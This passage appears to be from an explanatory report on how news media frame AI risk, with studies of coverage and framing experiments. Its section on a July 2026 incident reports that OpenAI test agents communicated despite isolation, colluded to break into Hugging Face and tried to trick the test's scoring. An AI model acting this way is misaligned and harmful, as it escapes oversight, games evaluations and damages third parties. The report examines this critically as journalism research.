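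Some of the wording that attributed a mind to AI was hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters." But only about 6 percent of the sentences used a negation to deny that the model had agency.

Metaphors of mind were therefore too rare in those years to explain much hype or doom framing. Wording that describes AI as acting was common, but it is often the clearest way to report what happened. If an AI agent breaks into a website, a reporter who avoids saying so will hide the failure from readers.

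### The news wave of September 2026

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on X on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

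Coxon's full argument was more specific than that sentence. Stanciuc reported that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake. He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

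Coxon's post had 169 million views after a week, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike made a nearly identical complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon began a media tour the day he posted, and within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had joined calls for a slowdown. This happened in the same quarter that the monitoring company CARMA first counted more fear than excitement in AI news.

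Forlini (2026) notes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon named no project a company could shut down and no leader who should resign. He also published no emails or screenshots showing that executives had ignored a danger, and he proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy" as a result. Ian Krietzberg of *Puck* said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Forlini still thought the post was valuable, partly because a warning without details might make it easier for other employees to speak up.

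Several critics also questioned Coxon's experience. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, put his time at Anthropic at about six weeks, or a few months at most, and Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, put it at four months. His short time there is a good reason to doubt that he knew Anthropic well, but a weak reason to doubt his knowledge of AI companies in general, because he had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

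Other critics blamed the press. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, wrote that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Bode was much harsher, arguing that doom stories let news organizations chase clicks without challenging the wealthy and powerful. He objected that the *New York Times* had presented Coxon as a brave rebel although Coxon and others offered "zero evidence".

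Bode is right that reporters could have asked for more. But he weakens his case for precise reporting by restating the warning in a form that is easier to dismiss. He says the press told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill everyone. Coxon's post was about what companies were racing to build, and a future system could be dangerous without being conscious.

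### Criti-hype

Many of the September critics used the word criti-hype. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Meta tells investors that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta has a "mind-control ray" are repeating that sales pitch, though they may think they are attacking the company.

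Applied to AI, the argument has three steps:

1. A warning that a product could end humanity tells people that the product is extremely powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was marketing when he called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important and scary project in history.
2. Apparent power attracts money. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that a technology able to destroy everyone also seems worth a massive share of society's resources. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, says such ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".
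3. Fear leads to rules that suit companies already in the market. The Nation points to Altman's proposal for a system under which, in its account, only firms with enough money to invest in safety could develop AI. Bode expects protectionist AI laws in 2027.

Critics often add that warnings distract people from present harms. This is Lennard's main criticism in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026).

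The first step is plausible, but power attracts customers only if they think they can control it. A bank might want software that finds every flaw in its network, but a warning that the software could escape might deter the bank.

Evidence on the second step is mixed. In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* describes Anthropic's stock market debut as the largest ever. It came on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's post, so the alarm didn't prevent a successful sale of shares. But the debut doesn't show that fear raised the price, because investors had many other reasons to buy, including the company's fast-growing revenue. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September alarm, which is the opposite of what an advertiser would want.

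The third step, that AI companies want regulation to keep out smaller rivals, also has a problem. In 2024 much of the industry opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. But the companies may have wanted only rules that they helped to write. The Nation notes that Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned AI law at about the time he was proposing his own regulatory system.

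Some proponents of the theory don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Lennard considers it a waste of time to speculate about what executives believe. This makes the theory fairer but harder to test, because proof that a warning is sincere no longer counts against it. It also means the theory can't be used to determine whether a warning is correct, since a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

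Seymour therefore argues separately that the warnings are wrong. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who say a model has a goal are describing a regular pattern in its output, and the warnings treat that pattern as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He has a point about loose language, but a pattern of behavior can harm people whether or not there is a mind behind it. If an agent regularly works around attempts to shut it down, its operators have a problem even if "goal" is only shorthand.

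A day after publishing Seymour, Jacobin printed a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips accepts that companies exaggerate, but wants unions and governments to confront AI's dangers instead of dismissing them as hype.

### The advocacy-network account

A rival explanation is that the alarm comes from a social movement. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good, and some of them prioritize preventing human extinction. The rationalist community, which overlaps with them, grew up around online forums about reasoning and AI risk. On this account, the two communities developed the argument that AI poses an existential risk, and people and organizations close to them then brought it to reporters.

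The history supports much of this. Seymour traces the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and says effective altruists have long discussed p(doom) in their forums. He also describes Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, as close to the movement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received money from donors aligned with effective altruism, organized a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, giving reporters a short text and famous names.

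The timing counts against the theory that the alarm began as marketing. By Seymour's own account, fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell, seven years before it released ChatGPT. Companies didn't invent the fear as marketing, though they may have found later that it was good for business.

The advocacy account also has weaknesses. Hinton was famous for research on neural networks long before he warned about extinction, so he is hard to describe as a product of either community. Activists also disagree with one another. Jones published his attack on criti-hype with Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI, which suggests that not all opponents of the industry spread the extinction warning. Finally, knowing where people learned an argument doesn't show that it is wrong.

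### Sincere warnings and real incidents

The simplest alternative is that reporters are conveying what worried experts say about real events. Coxon's conduct is some evidence for this. According to an Axios report that Forlini cites, he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, and with them any profit from the coming stock market debut. Bode says Coxon had already made a small fortune, which would make the sacrifice less painful, but it is still an odd thing for someone promoting the company to do. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence also seems like poor advertising.

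The Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also backed Coxon's account. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their request followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and agents broke into the website Hugging Face.

People who work in AI can be sincere and still be mistaken. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Employees have reasons to think their work is momentous, but they also see unreleased systems that outsiders can't. Jones's list of failed predictions includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Elon Musk's promise to put a man on Mars. These failures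 are a reason to distrust hype from technology executives, but a weaker reason to distrust warnings from their researchers.

Sincere concern also can't explain the timing by itself, since prominent researchers had been saying similar things since 2023. Forlini thinks the Hugging Face break-in gave people a concrete example. Lichtenberg emphasizes public anger about data centers, which turned into majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who already distrusted AI companies were ready to believe a researcher who accused two of those companies of recklessness.

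Lennard finds the same timing suspicious, because executives were talking about distant dangers just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. But a warning that AI may kill everyone seems a poor way to calm people who already oppose the industry. The timing fits both explanations and doesn't favor hers.

Chance may also have mattered. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. A small early advantage, such as a repost by a popular account, can start a cascade. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

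### Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

Some critics said the warning had no factual basis for claiming that recursive self-improvement was happening. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Bode called the claim "documentably" false, and in October Jones wrote that there was no evidence for it.

Much of the public evidence at the time came from the companies selling AI, so reporters had good reason to want an independent source. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report, "When A.I. Builds Itself", which suggested that AI could be moving closer to designing its own successors. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) praised an article in which the computer scientist Cal Newport criticized the report.

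A company's report on its own models is weak evidence but still evidence, so Jones overstated the case. The report also doesn't show that AI can already design its successors. Bode's claim is harder to support than Jones's, because showing that something is false also takes evidence.

Even if AI speeds up research, progress would not necessarily run away. If AI doubled the pace of progress, work that used to take two years would take one. Runaway progress would occur only if that time kept shrinking as each new generation of AI sped up work on the next. Faster progress also would not by itself show that people will lose control.

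## How often does AI news explain specific failures, oversight and trade-offs?

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI news explains how a system failed, who oversees it and what trade-offs its safeguards involve. The closest evidence comes from two studies that counted which risks journalists mentioned between 2022 and 2024. Existential risk made up a small part of that coverage, so it can't have displaced many mentions of other dangers. But neither study recorded whether journalists who mentioned a danger such as discrimination or fraud also explained how it happened or who should have prevented it.

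### The risks that journalists mention

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language coverage from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 AI-related terms and kept articles from national news outlets. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the articles they tried to download, which left 42,853.

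They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, summarize each negative effect of AI that an article reported. It found at least one in 16,312 articles, or 38 percent. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, agreeing almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97), and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could mention several kinds of risk, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent:

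| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job loss and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as overreliance and loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as child abuse material and harassment) | 8.3% |
| Existential (such as extinction and loss of control) | 7.2% |
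| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk was the fifth most common of six risk categories, even though it included wars and cyber conflicts that might follow a loss of control. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of those the researchers downloaded. Privacy and discrimination each appeared almost twice as often, and economic risks more than three times as often.

These shares don't show how often articles about extinction also discuss discrimination, which would test displacement more directly. The study also ends almost two years before the alarm of September 2026, when the balance may have been different.

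A bigger problem is that the ranking leaves out six of the researchers' twelve original categories because GPT-4o wasn't good enough at recognizing them. One of the six was system and operational risks, which covers poor performance, safety failures and service interruptions, and another was AI governance risks. Critics say the news neglects these subjects, but the study can't show how common they were.

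GPT-4o also made mistakes in the categories that the researchers kept. They kept a category if the model's recall was at least 0.70, meaning it found at least 70 percent of the harms that people had placed there. In some of these categories, its precision was only in the low to mid 60 percent range, meaning people agreed with under two-thirds of its choices. These errors partly cancel out, because the model's count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision. With a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.63, it would count about 11 percent too many harms. An error of that size might reverse the order of existential risk and content safety, but it couldn't move existential risk near the top.

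### Countries and political leanings

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same researchers compared six countries (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They used the same database and period as in the first study, so the two samples probably overlap and the second is not independent confirmation of the first. This time GPT-4o sorted harms from 12,385 articles into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It matched human judgment much better than in the 27-country study, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.60.

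The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned four of the seven kinds of risk:

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| UK | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
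| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

The widest gap is between South Africa and Israel on socioeconomic and environmental harm. Allaham and colleagues suggest that concern for social justice may explain the South African figure, but they don't claim expertise in each country and they read only free articles in English.

This study counts existential risk under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that also covers unreliable chatbots and appeared in 20.0 percent of US articles. Left-leaning US outlets tended to write about weak guardrails and poor performance, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction. Two newspapers could therefore have the same share of articles in this category even if one explained failures and the other predicted human extinction.

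"Discrimination" also meant different things to different outlets. It appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning US outlets and 24.9 percent of articles from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and Google's Gemini depicting the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color.

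The choice of categories can reverse a finding. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets in North America mentioned societal risks more than any other group, in 58.8 percent of their articles. In the six-country study, right-leaning US outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks less than any other group, in 25.7 percent. This is probably because the first study counts political deception as a societal risk, while the second counts it as malicious use, which right-leaning outlets mentioned more than any other group (43.1 percent).

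Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. The highest figure, 23.1 percent, came from right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few of them. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent, and lowest in Africa.

### Mentioning a risk and explaining it

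Suppose a reporter spends months investigating how facial recognition software led police to arrest the wrong person, and a columnist remarks in passing that AI is biased. Both studies would reduce each article to a short summary of the harm and put both articles under discrimination or a similar heading. The summaries would leave out who was responsible, what safeguard failed and what a better one would cost. They would also leave out the benefits, so the method can't detect whether an article weighed benefits against harms.

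Earlier studies of tone have the same limitation. The study of three US newspapers, for example, counted articles that raised concerns about oversight, but an article can raise them by quoting a senator who wants more oversight, without explaining what an overseer would do.

Journalists do report specific AI failures. To choose their search terms, Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles about 529 incidents, or about five per incident, from the AI Incident Database, which records AI failures around the world. They also credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. But the database only collects articles about failures, so it can't show what share of AI news is concrete.

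Research from before ChatGPT suggests that superficial coverage of AI's ethical issues was a bigger problem than neglect. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) describes the media's attention to ethics as increasing but "shallow," citing Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević's 2020 study of that coverage.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The academics complained that popular stories presented AI as either a threat or the answer to every problem, and left out its everyday uses. One said AI was doing a lot of good work in factories, farms, supply chains and postal processing, which stories seldom cover. Another, who had very poor eyesight, was eager for self-driving cars, but their partner distrusted them. A story about whether self-driving cars are good or bad would leave out such differences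 between people, even within one household.

Several interviewees also noticed that science fiction tends to hide the people who design and operate a machine, so the machine seems responsible for their decisions. One cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which puts the mission above the lives of the crew. The interviewee called this an error of specification, meaning that somebody gave the computer the wrong priorities.

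As Chubb and colleagues acknowledge, these interviews show what experts believed about AI stories, not what the stories contained. The interviewers asked which narratives were dominant, and the experts' answers covered films and corporate marketing as well as news. Some of the advice is also out of date. Several academics wanted stories to stick to AI's existing abilities because they thought human-level AI belonged in fiction, but six years later reporters had to cover a real event that sounded like a film plot.

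### Reports of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, from the AI evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

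The definition of concrete coverage gives five things to look for in news of the event: the system, the failure, the responsible party, the safeguard and the safeguard's trade-offs. The comparison below illustrates how reports of one event differ, but it can't show how often AI news takes each form because it isn't a sample of AI news.

Early reports were vague about the system. Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), published the day OpenAI disclosed its role, opened by describing an "autonomous agent" powered by advanced models. Greenblatt (2026) later wrote, in a summary of the investigation, that an internal model was responsible for most of the activity and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for roughly 5 percent. Readers need that detail to know whether the danger came from a product they could use or from a model only OpenAI had.

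The early description of the failure was right in outline. Reuters reported that the agent escaped containment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to satisfy its testing goal. That sounds like one program acting alone, but the investigators found hundreds of agents cooperating. Their account is more alarming in that respect, but also more mundane, because many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake.

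Reports differed most over who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had partnered with Hugging Face to "address security incident during model evaluation", a title that doesn't say who caused the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, blamed the models in its headline, much as science fiction does, but explained further down that people at OpenAI had chosen to turn off some safeguards for the test. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the company's conduct, reporting that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27.

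Coverage of the safeguards became more specific over time. On the first day, OpenAI said only that it was reinforcing them. Two days later, ABC News reported a call by the head of an AI governance company for more rigorous testing and containment before public release. By late August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described closer monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions.

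It is harder to establish whether these safeguards work. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check this claim because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. A reporter who repeats the claim names a safeguard but gives readers only OpenAI's word that it would have worked.

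The trade-off was the last part of the story to be reported. On August 18, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had stopped some of its training after the break-in. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) added that the largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold. Reporters could not have included these facts in July, so a study that scores each article separately would make the coverage look less informative than it was for someone who kept reading.

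The test itself also involved a trade-off. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI’s Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, an article for investors, notes in its description that OpenAI disabled safety classifiers to measure the models' maximum hacking ability. Leaving the classifiers on would have made the test safer but might have hidden what the models could do. Anyone who tests dangerous abilities faces this dilemma, and a report that says only that the models went rogue leaves it out.

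### Hopeful, fearful and concrete versions

The same investor article has a hopeful headline that moves from the hack to Nvidia and CrowdStrike, which "Build the Defenses", and includes both companies' stock symbols. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) is fearful, with the question "Have we lost control?" above a line that says OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own".

A concrete version might read: "OpenAI turned off safeguards for a hacking test and missed warning signs. Hundreds of its AI agents then broke into Hugging Face, and the company paused some training for two weeks while it tightened monitoring." The table compares it with the two headlines, including the line below the fearful one:

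| Point | Hopeful headline | Fearful headline | Concrete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's agent | OpenAI technology | OpenAI's AI agents |
| Failure | Hacked Hugging Face | Possible loss of control | Hundreds broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| Responsible party | OpenAI, by implication | Missing | OpenAI, which turned off safeguards and missed warnings |
| Safeguard | Other companies' defenses | Missing | Tighter monitoring |
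| Cost of safeguard | Missing | Missing | Two-week pause in some training |

The hopeful headline is more specific than the fearful one, but it presents the break-in mainly as a business opportunity for security companies. The fearful headline raises a serious question but gives readers no facts to help answer it. The articles may cover what the headlines leave out.

The concrete version leaves out why the agents attacked and that they joined in despite recognizing that the attack was outside their assigned task. A reader might conclude that OpenAI had a security problem and fixed it. Someone worried about existential risk would say the most important omission is what more capable agents might do in the same position. The five points measure how specific a report is, and a specific report can still understate a danger.

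News that explains a specific failure can also be wrong. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary touches on all five points in two sentences, including the two-week halt, but it attributes the hack to "an AI agent". A week after the entry appeared, the outside investigators published their count of about 700 agents.

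### Proposals for better reporting

After studying Danish business news, Vestergaard and colleagues recommend that reporters quote a wider range of people, check whether AI's promises come true in practice, write more about barriers and companies that don't use AI, and encourage democratic debate about AI at work. Their figures suggest why checking the promises matters. More than half of the articles were mainly about either strategy and positioning (a third of all articles) or technology and development. A reporter can cover a company's AI strategy when it is announced, but has to go back later to find out whether it worked.

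There is some demand for such reporting. In an earlier study from the same fellowship program, several companies asked for more concrete coverage of how businesses use AI, instead of coverage that only calls it a threat or a revolution. But other readers may not want the same thing, and the companies may not want articles about their own failures.

Chubb and colleagues propose asking who is telling a story about AI, what kind of story it is and what the teller wants to achieve. For a quicker check, one of their interviewees suggested replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. "Software has a mind of its own" sounds odd, so the writer would have to explain what the software did. "Hundreds of software agents broke into a company's servers" still makes sense. The check helps with loose language, but it could also make a new kind of danger sound like an ordinary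 bug.

METR has a more detailed list of questions for investigators, which reporters could also use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants to know which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. It also wants investigators to look for the cause in the models' training and ask whether the developer's planned fix would address it. The list covers most of the five points but leaves out the trade-offs of that fix.

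Reporters can't answer many of these questions alone. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Much of the concrete detail about Hugging Face reached the news only after OpenAI published it or gave investigators access. Better reporting depends partly on what companies disclose, voluntarily or by law. Incident databases rely heavily on press articles, so they will have the same gaps.

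None of these proposals comes with a test of whether it leaves readers better informed, and neither does the main argument for keeping some drama, that a vivid frame can draw people to details they would otherwise miss. The Associated Press report opened by comparing the break-in to science fiction, then described the disabled safeguards and quoted a computer scientist who said OpenAI's talk of danger also impresses investors. One of the outside investigators did something similar in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The subtitle calls the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly the last, and the post then urges people to read the full report.

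Alarming headlines could plausibly draw more people to articles that explain specific AI failures, since negative words slightly increased clicks in headline experiments at Upworthy. But clicks don't show whether people read far enough to reach the explanation, and those who came for a story about rogue AI may remember only that. A publisher could test this by showing some visitors a vivid headline and others a plain one for the same article, then asking both groups about a detail of the failure, such as who had turned off the safeguards.

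## How do hopeful and fearful news frames change readers' views?

People who have just read a hopeful text about AI usually view AI more favorably than people who have just read a fearful one. A single sentence makes a small difference, and a full article can make a larger one. Support for regulation changes much less than beliefs about AI. One team questioned its participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on their policy views. Advocates have also tested which warnings are most likely to make people act, and warnings about extinction did worst.

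### How a framing experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether the two Warden articles change readers' minds. They recruit 1,500 people and randomly assign each to one of three groups. One group reads the hopeful article, another reads the fearful one, and a control group reads neither. Everyone then rates their support for developing AI from 0 to 4. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and earlier opinions.

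Comparison with the control group shows which article changed readers' support. If support averages 2.6 among readers of the hopeful article and 2.4 among readers of the fearful one, the hopeful article may have raised support, the fearful one may have lowered it, or both may be true. If the control group also averages 2.6, the fearful article probably lowered support.

A gap of 0.2 points means little until we know how much people's answers vary anyway. Researchers therefore often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. The result is an effect size called Cohen's d:

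d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages. With a standard deviation of 1, the Warden gap gives a d of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random reader of the hopeful article would be more favorable than a random reader of the fearful one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

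Groups also differ a little by chance. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the articles had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A significant effect can still be tiny. A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real effect, because the effect may be too small for the sample to detect.

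### A sentence and a picture

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the shortest texts, in a survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a "social progress" sentence, which said AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

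Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it and banning it altogether. The researchers reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three:

| Text | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the fearful one. Bingaman and colleagues report a small difference of 0.17 standard deviations, although their published averages give about 0.20, which is also small. The control group's average was halfway between the other two, so each sentence may have moved opinion by about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to detect reliably with groups of about 500 people.

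The researchers also showed most participants pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or movie villains such as the Terminator. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the fearful one appeared with the villains. That gap of about half a point probably overstates the pictures' effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 combinations, each seen by only about 120 people.

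### Full articles

In May 2024, a team of American researchers tested a stronger version of the same idea. They wrote two mock news articles of just over 400 words each. One described how AI could improve medical diagnosis, work, public safety and education. The other described harms in the same areas, such as students who never learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI. The final sample had 829 people who read the benefits article, 877 who read the risks article and 1,330 in the control group.

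The risks article had roughly twice the effect of the benefits article. On a seven-point scale, it lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points after the risks article and rose by 0.24 after the benefits article.

Opinions on regulation moved much less than expectations did. The risks article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations. The benefits article didn't significantly reduce the importance people gave to regulation. Hopeful coverage may therefore make people like AI more without making them want less oversight.

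The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article to read. The groups that read articles therefore lost some inattentive or impatient people whom the control group kept, which weakens comparisons with the control group.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a narrower subject on 2,142 Americans. Their positive text said AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more alongside efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Their negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither. The table shows how far each text moved answers from the control group's average, on scales from −100 to 100:

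| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed readers' beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. One reason may be that people already favored stricter rules, since the control group averaged 41.65.

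The effects on regulation are also less certain than the study's abstract suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in that direction. The increase after the negative text was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the decrease after the positive text was not (p = 0.069). The more common two-sided test would double both p-values, putting both above the 0.05 threshold.

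The positive text had a large effect on support for subsidies, probably because both the text and the subsidies concerned energy use in buildings. This suggests that a text can move opinion on a policy when it explains what that policy would affect. Whether the text named a scientist or a news article as its source made almost no difference.

These texts, like most news stories, differed in their facts as well as their emphasis. Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher, says in Science Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026) that framing concerns how people present information, not which information they choose. By that definition, an experiment partly tests the effect of the information itself if one group reads about efficient buildings and another reads about chatbots that use a lot of power.

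### Trust in AI

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in Germany in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read an article about a study in which an AI chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Each version of the article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

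When the article called the chatbot neither warm nor precise, readers of the progress version trusted AI more than readers of the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The study's other estimates imply that this advantage almost disappeared when the article called the chatbot warm (0.03 points) or precise (−0.05 points). Averaged over the three conditions (warm, precise and no description), it was about 0.14 points. These reassuring descriptions seem to have raised trust among readers of the risk version enough to close the gap.

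In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labor shortages that emphasized either progress or risk, then used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces. The article had no significant overall effect on their trust in the chatbot. But the progress version made people less afraid, and the researchers estimate that this raised trust by about 0.05 points. People may judge a chatbot mostly by their own experience once they have used it. The weak effect could also be because the article and the chatbot conversation covered different subjects.

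Neither German experiment had a control group that didn't read a framed article, so the researchers can't tell whether progress framing raised trust or risk framing lowered it.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, found much larger differences, but between AI and other scientific advances rather than between hopeful and fearful frames. They randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read three short texts about either kind of advance. People trusted the AI advance less in all three areas, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating.

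The gaps are hard to interpret because the texts compared very different things. In medicine, both texts described progress against cancer, one through an AI program that detects cervical cancer and the other through a possible treatment for ovarian cancer. In dating, one group read about romance with chatbots such as Replika, while the other read about how hormones and brain chemistry contribute to love. A person can distrust a chatbot partner without distrusting AI in general. Still, the results suggest that people's reactions to AI news depend heavily on what the AI is for, so an average effect of "AI coverage" may hide large differences between stories.

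### Policies and petitions

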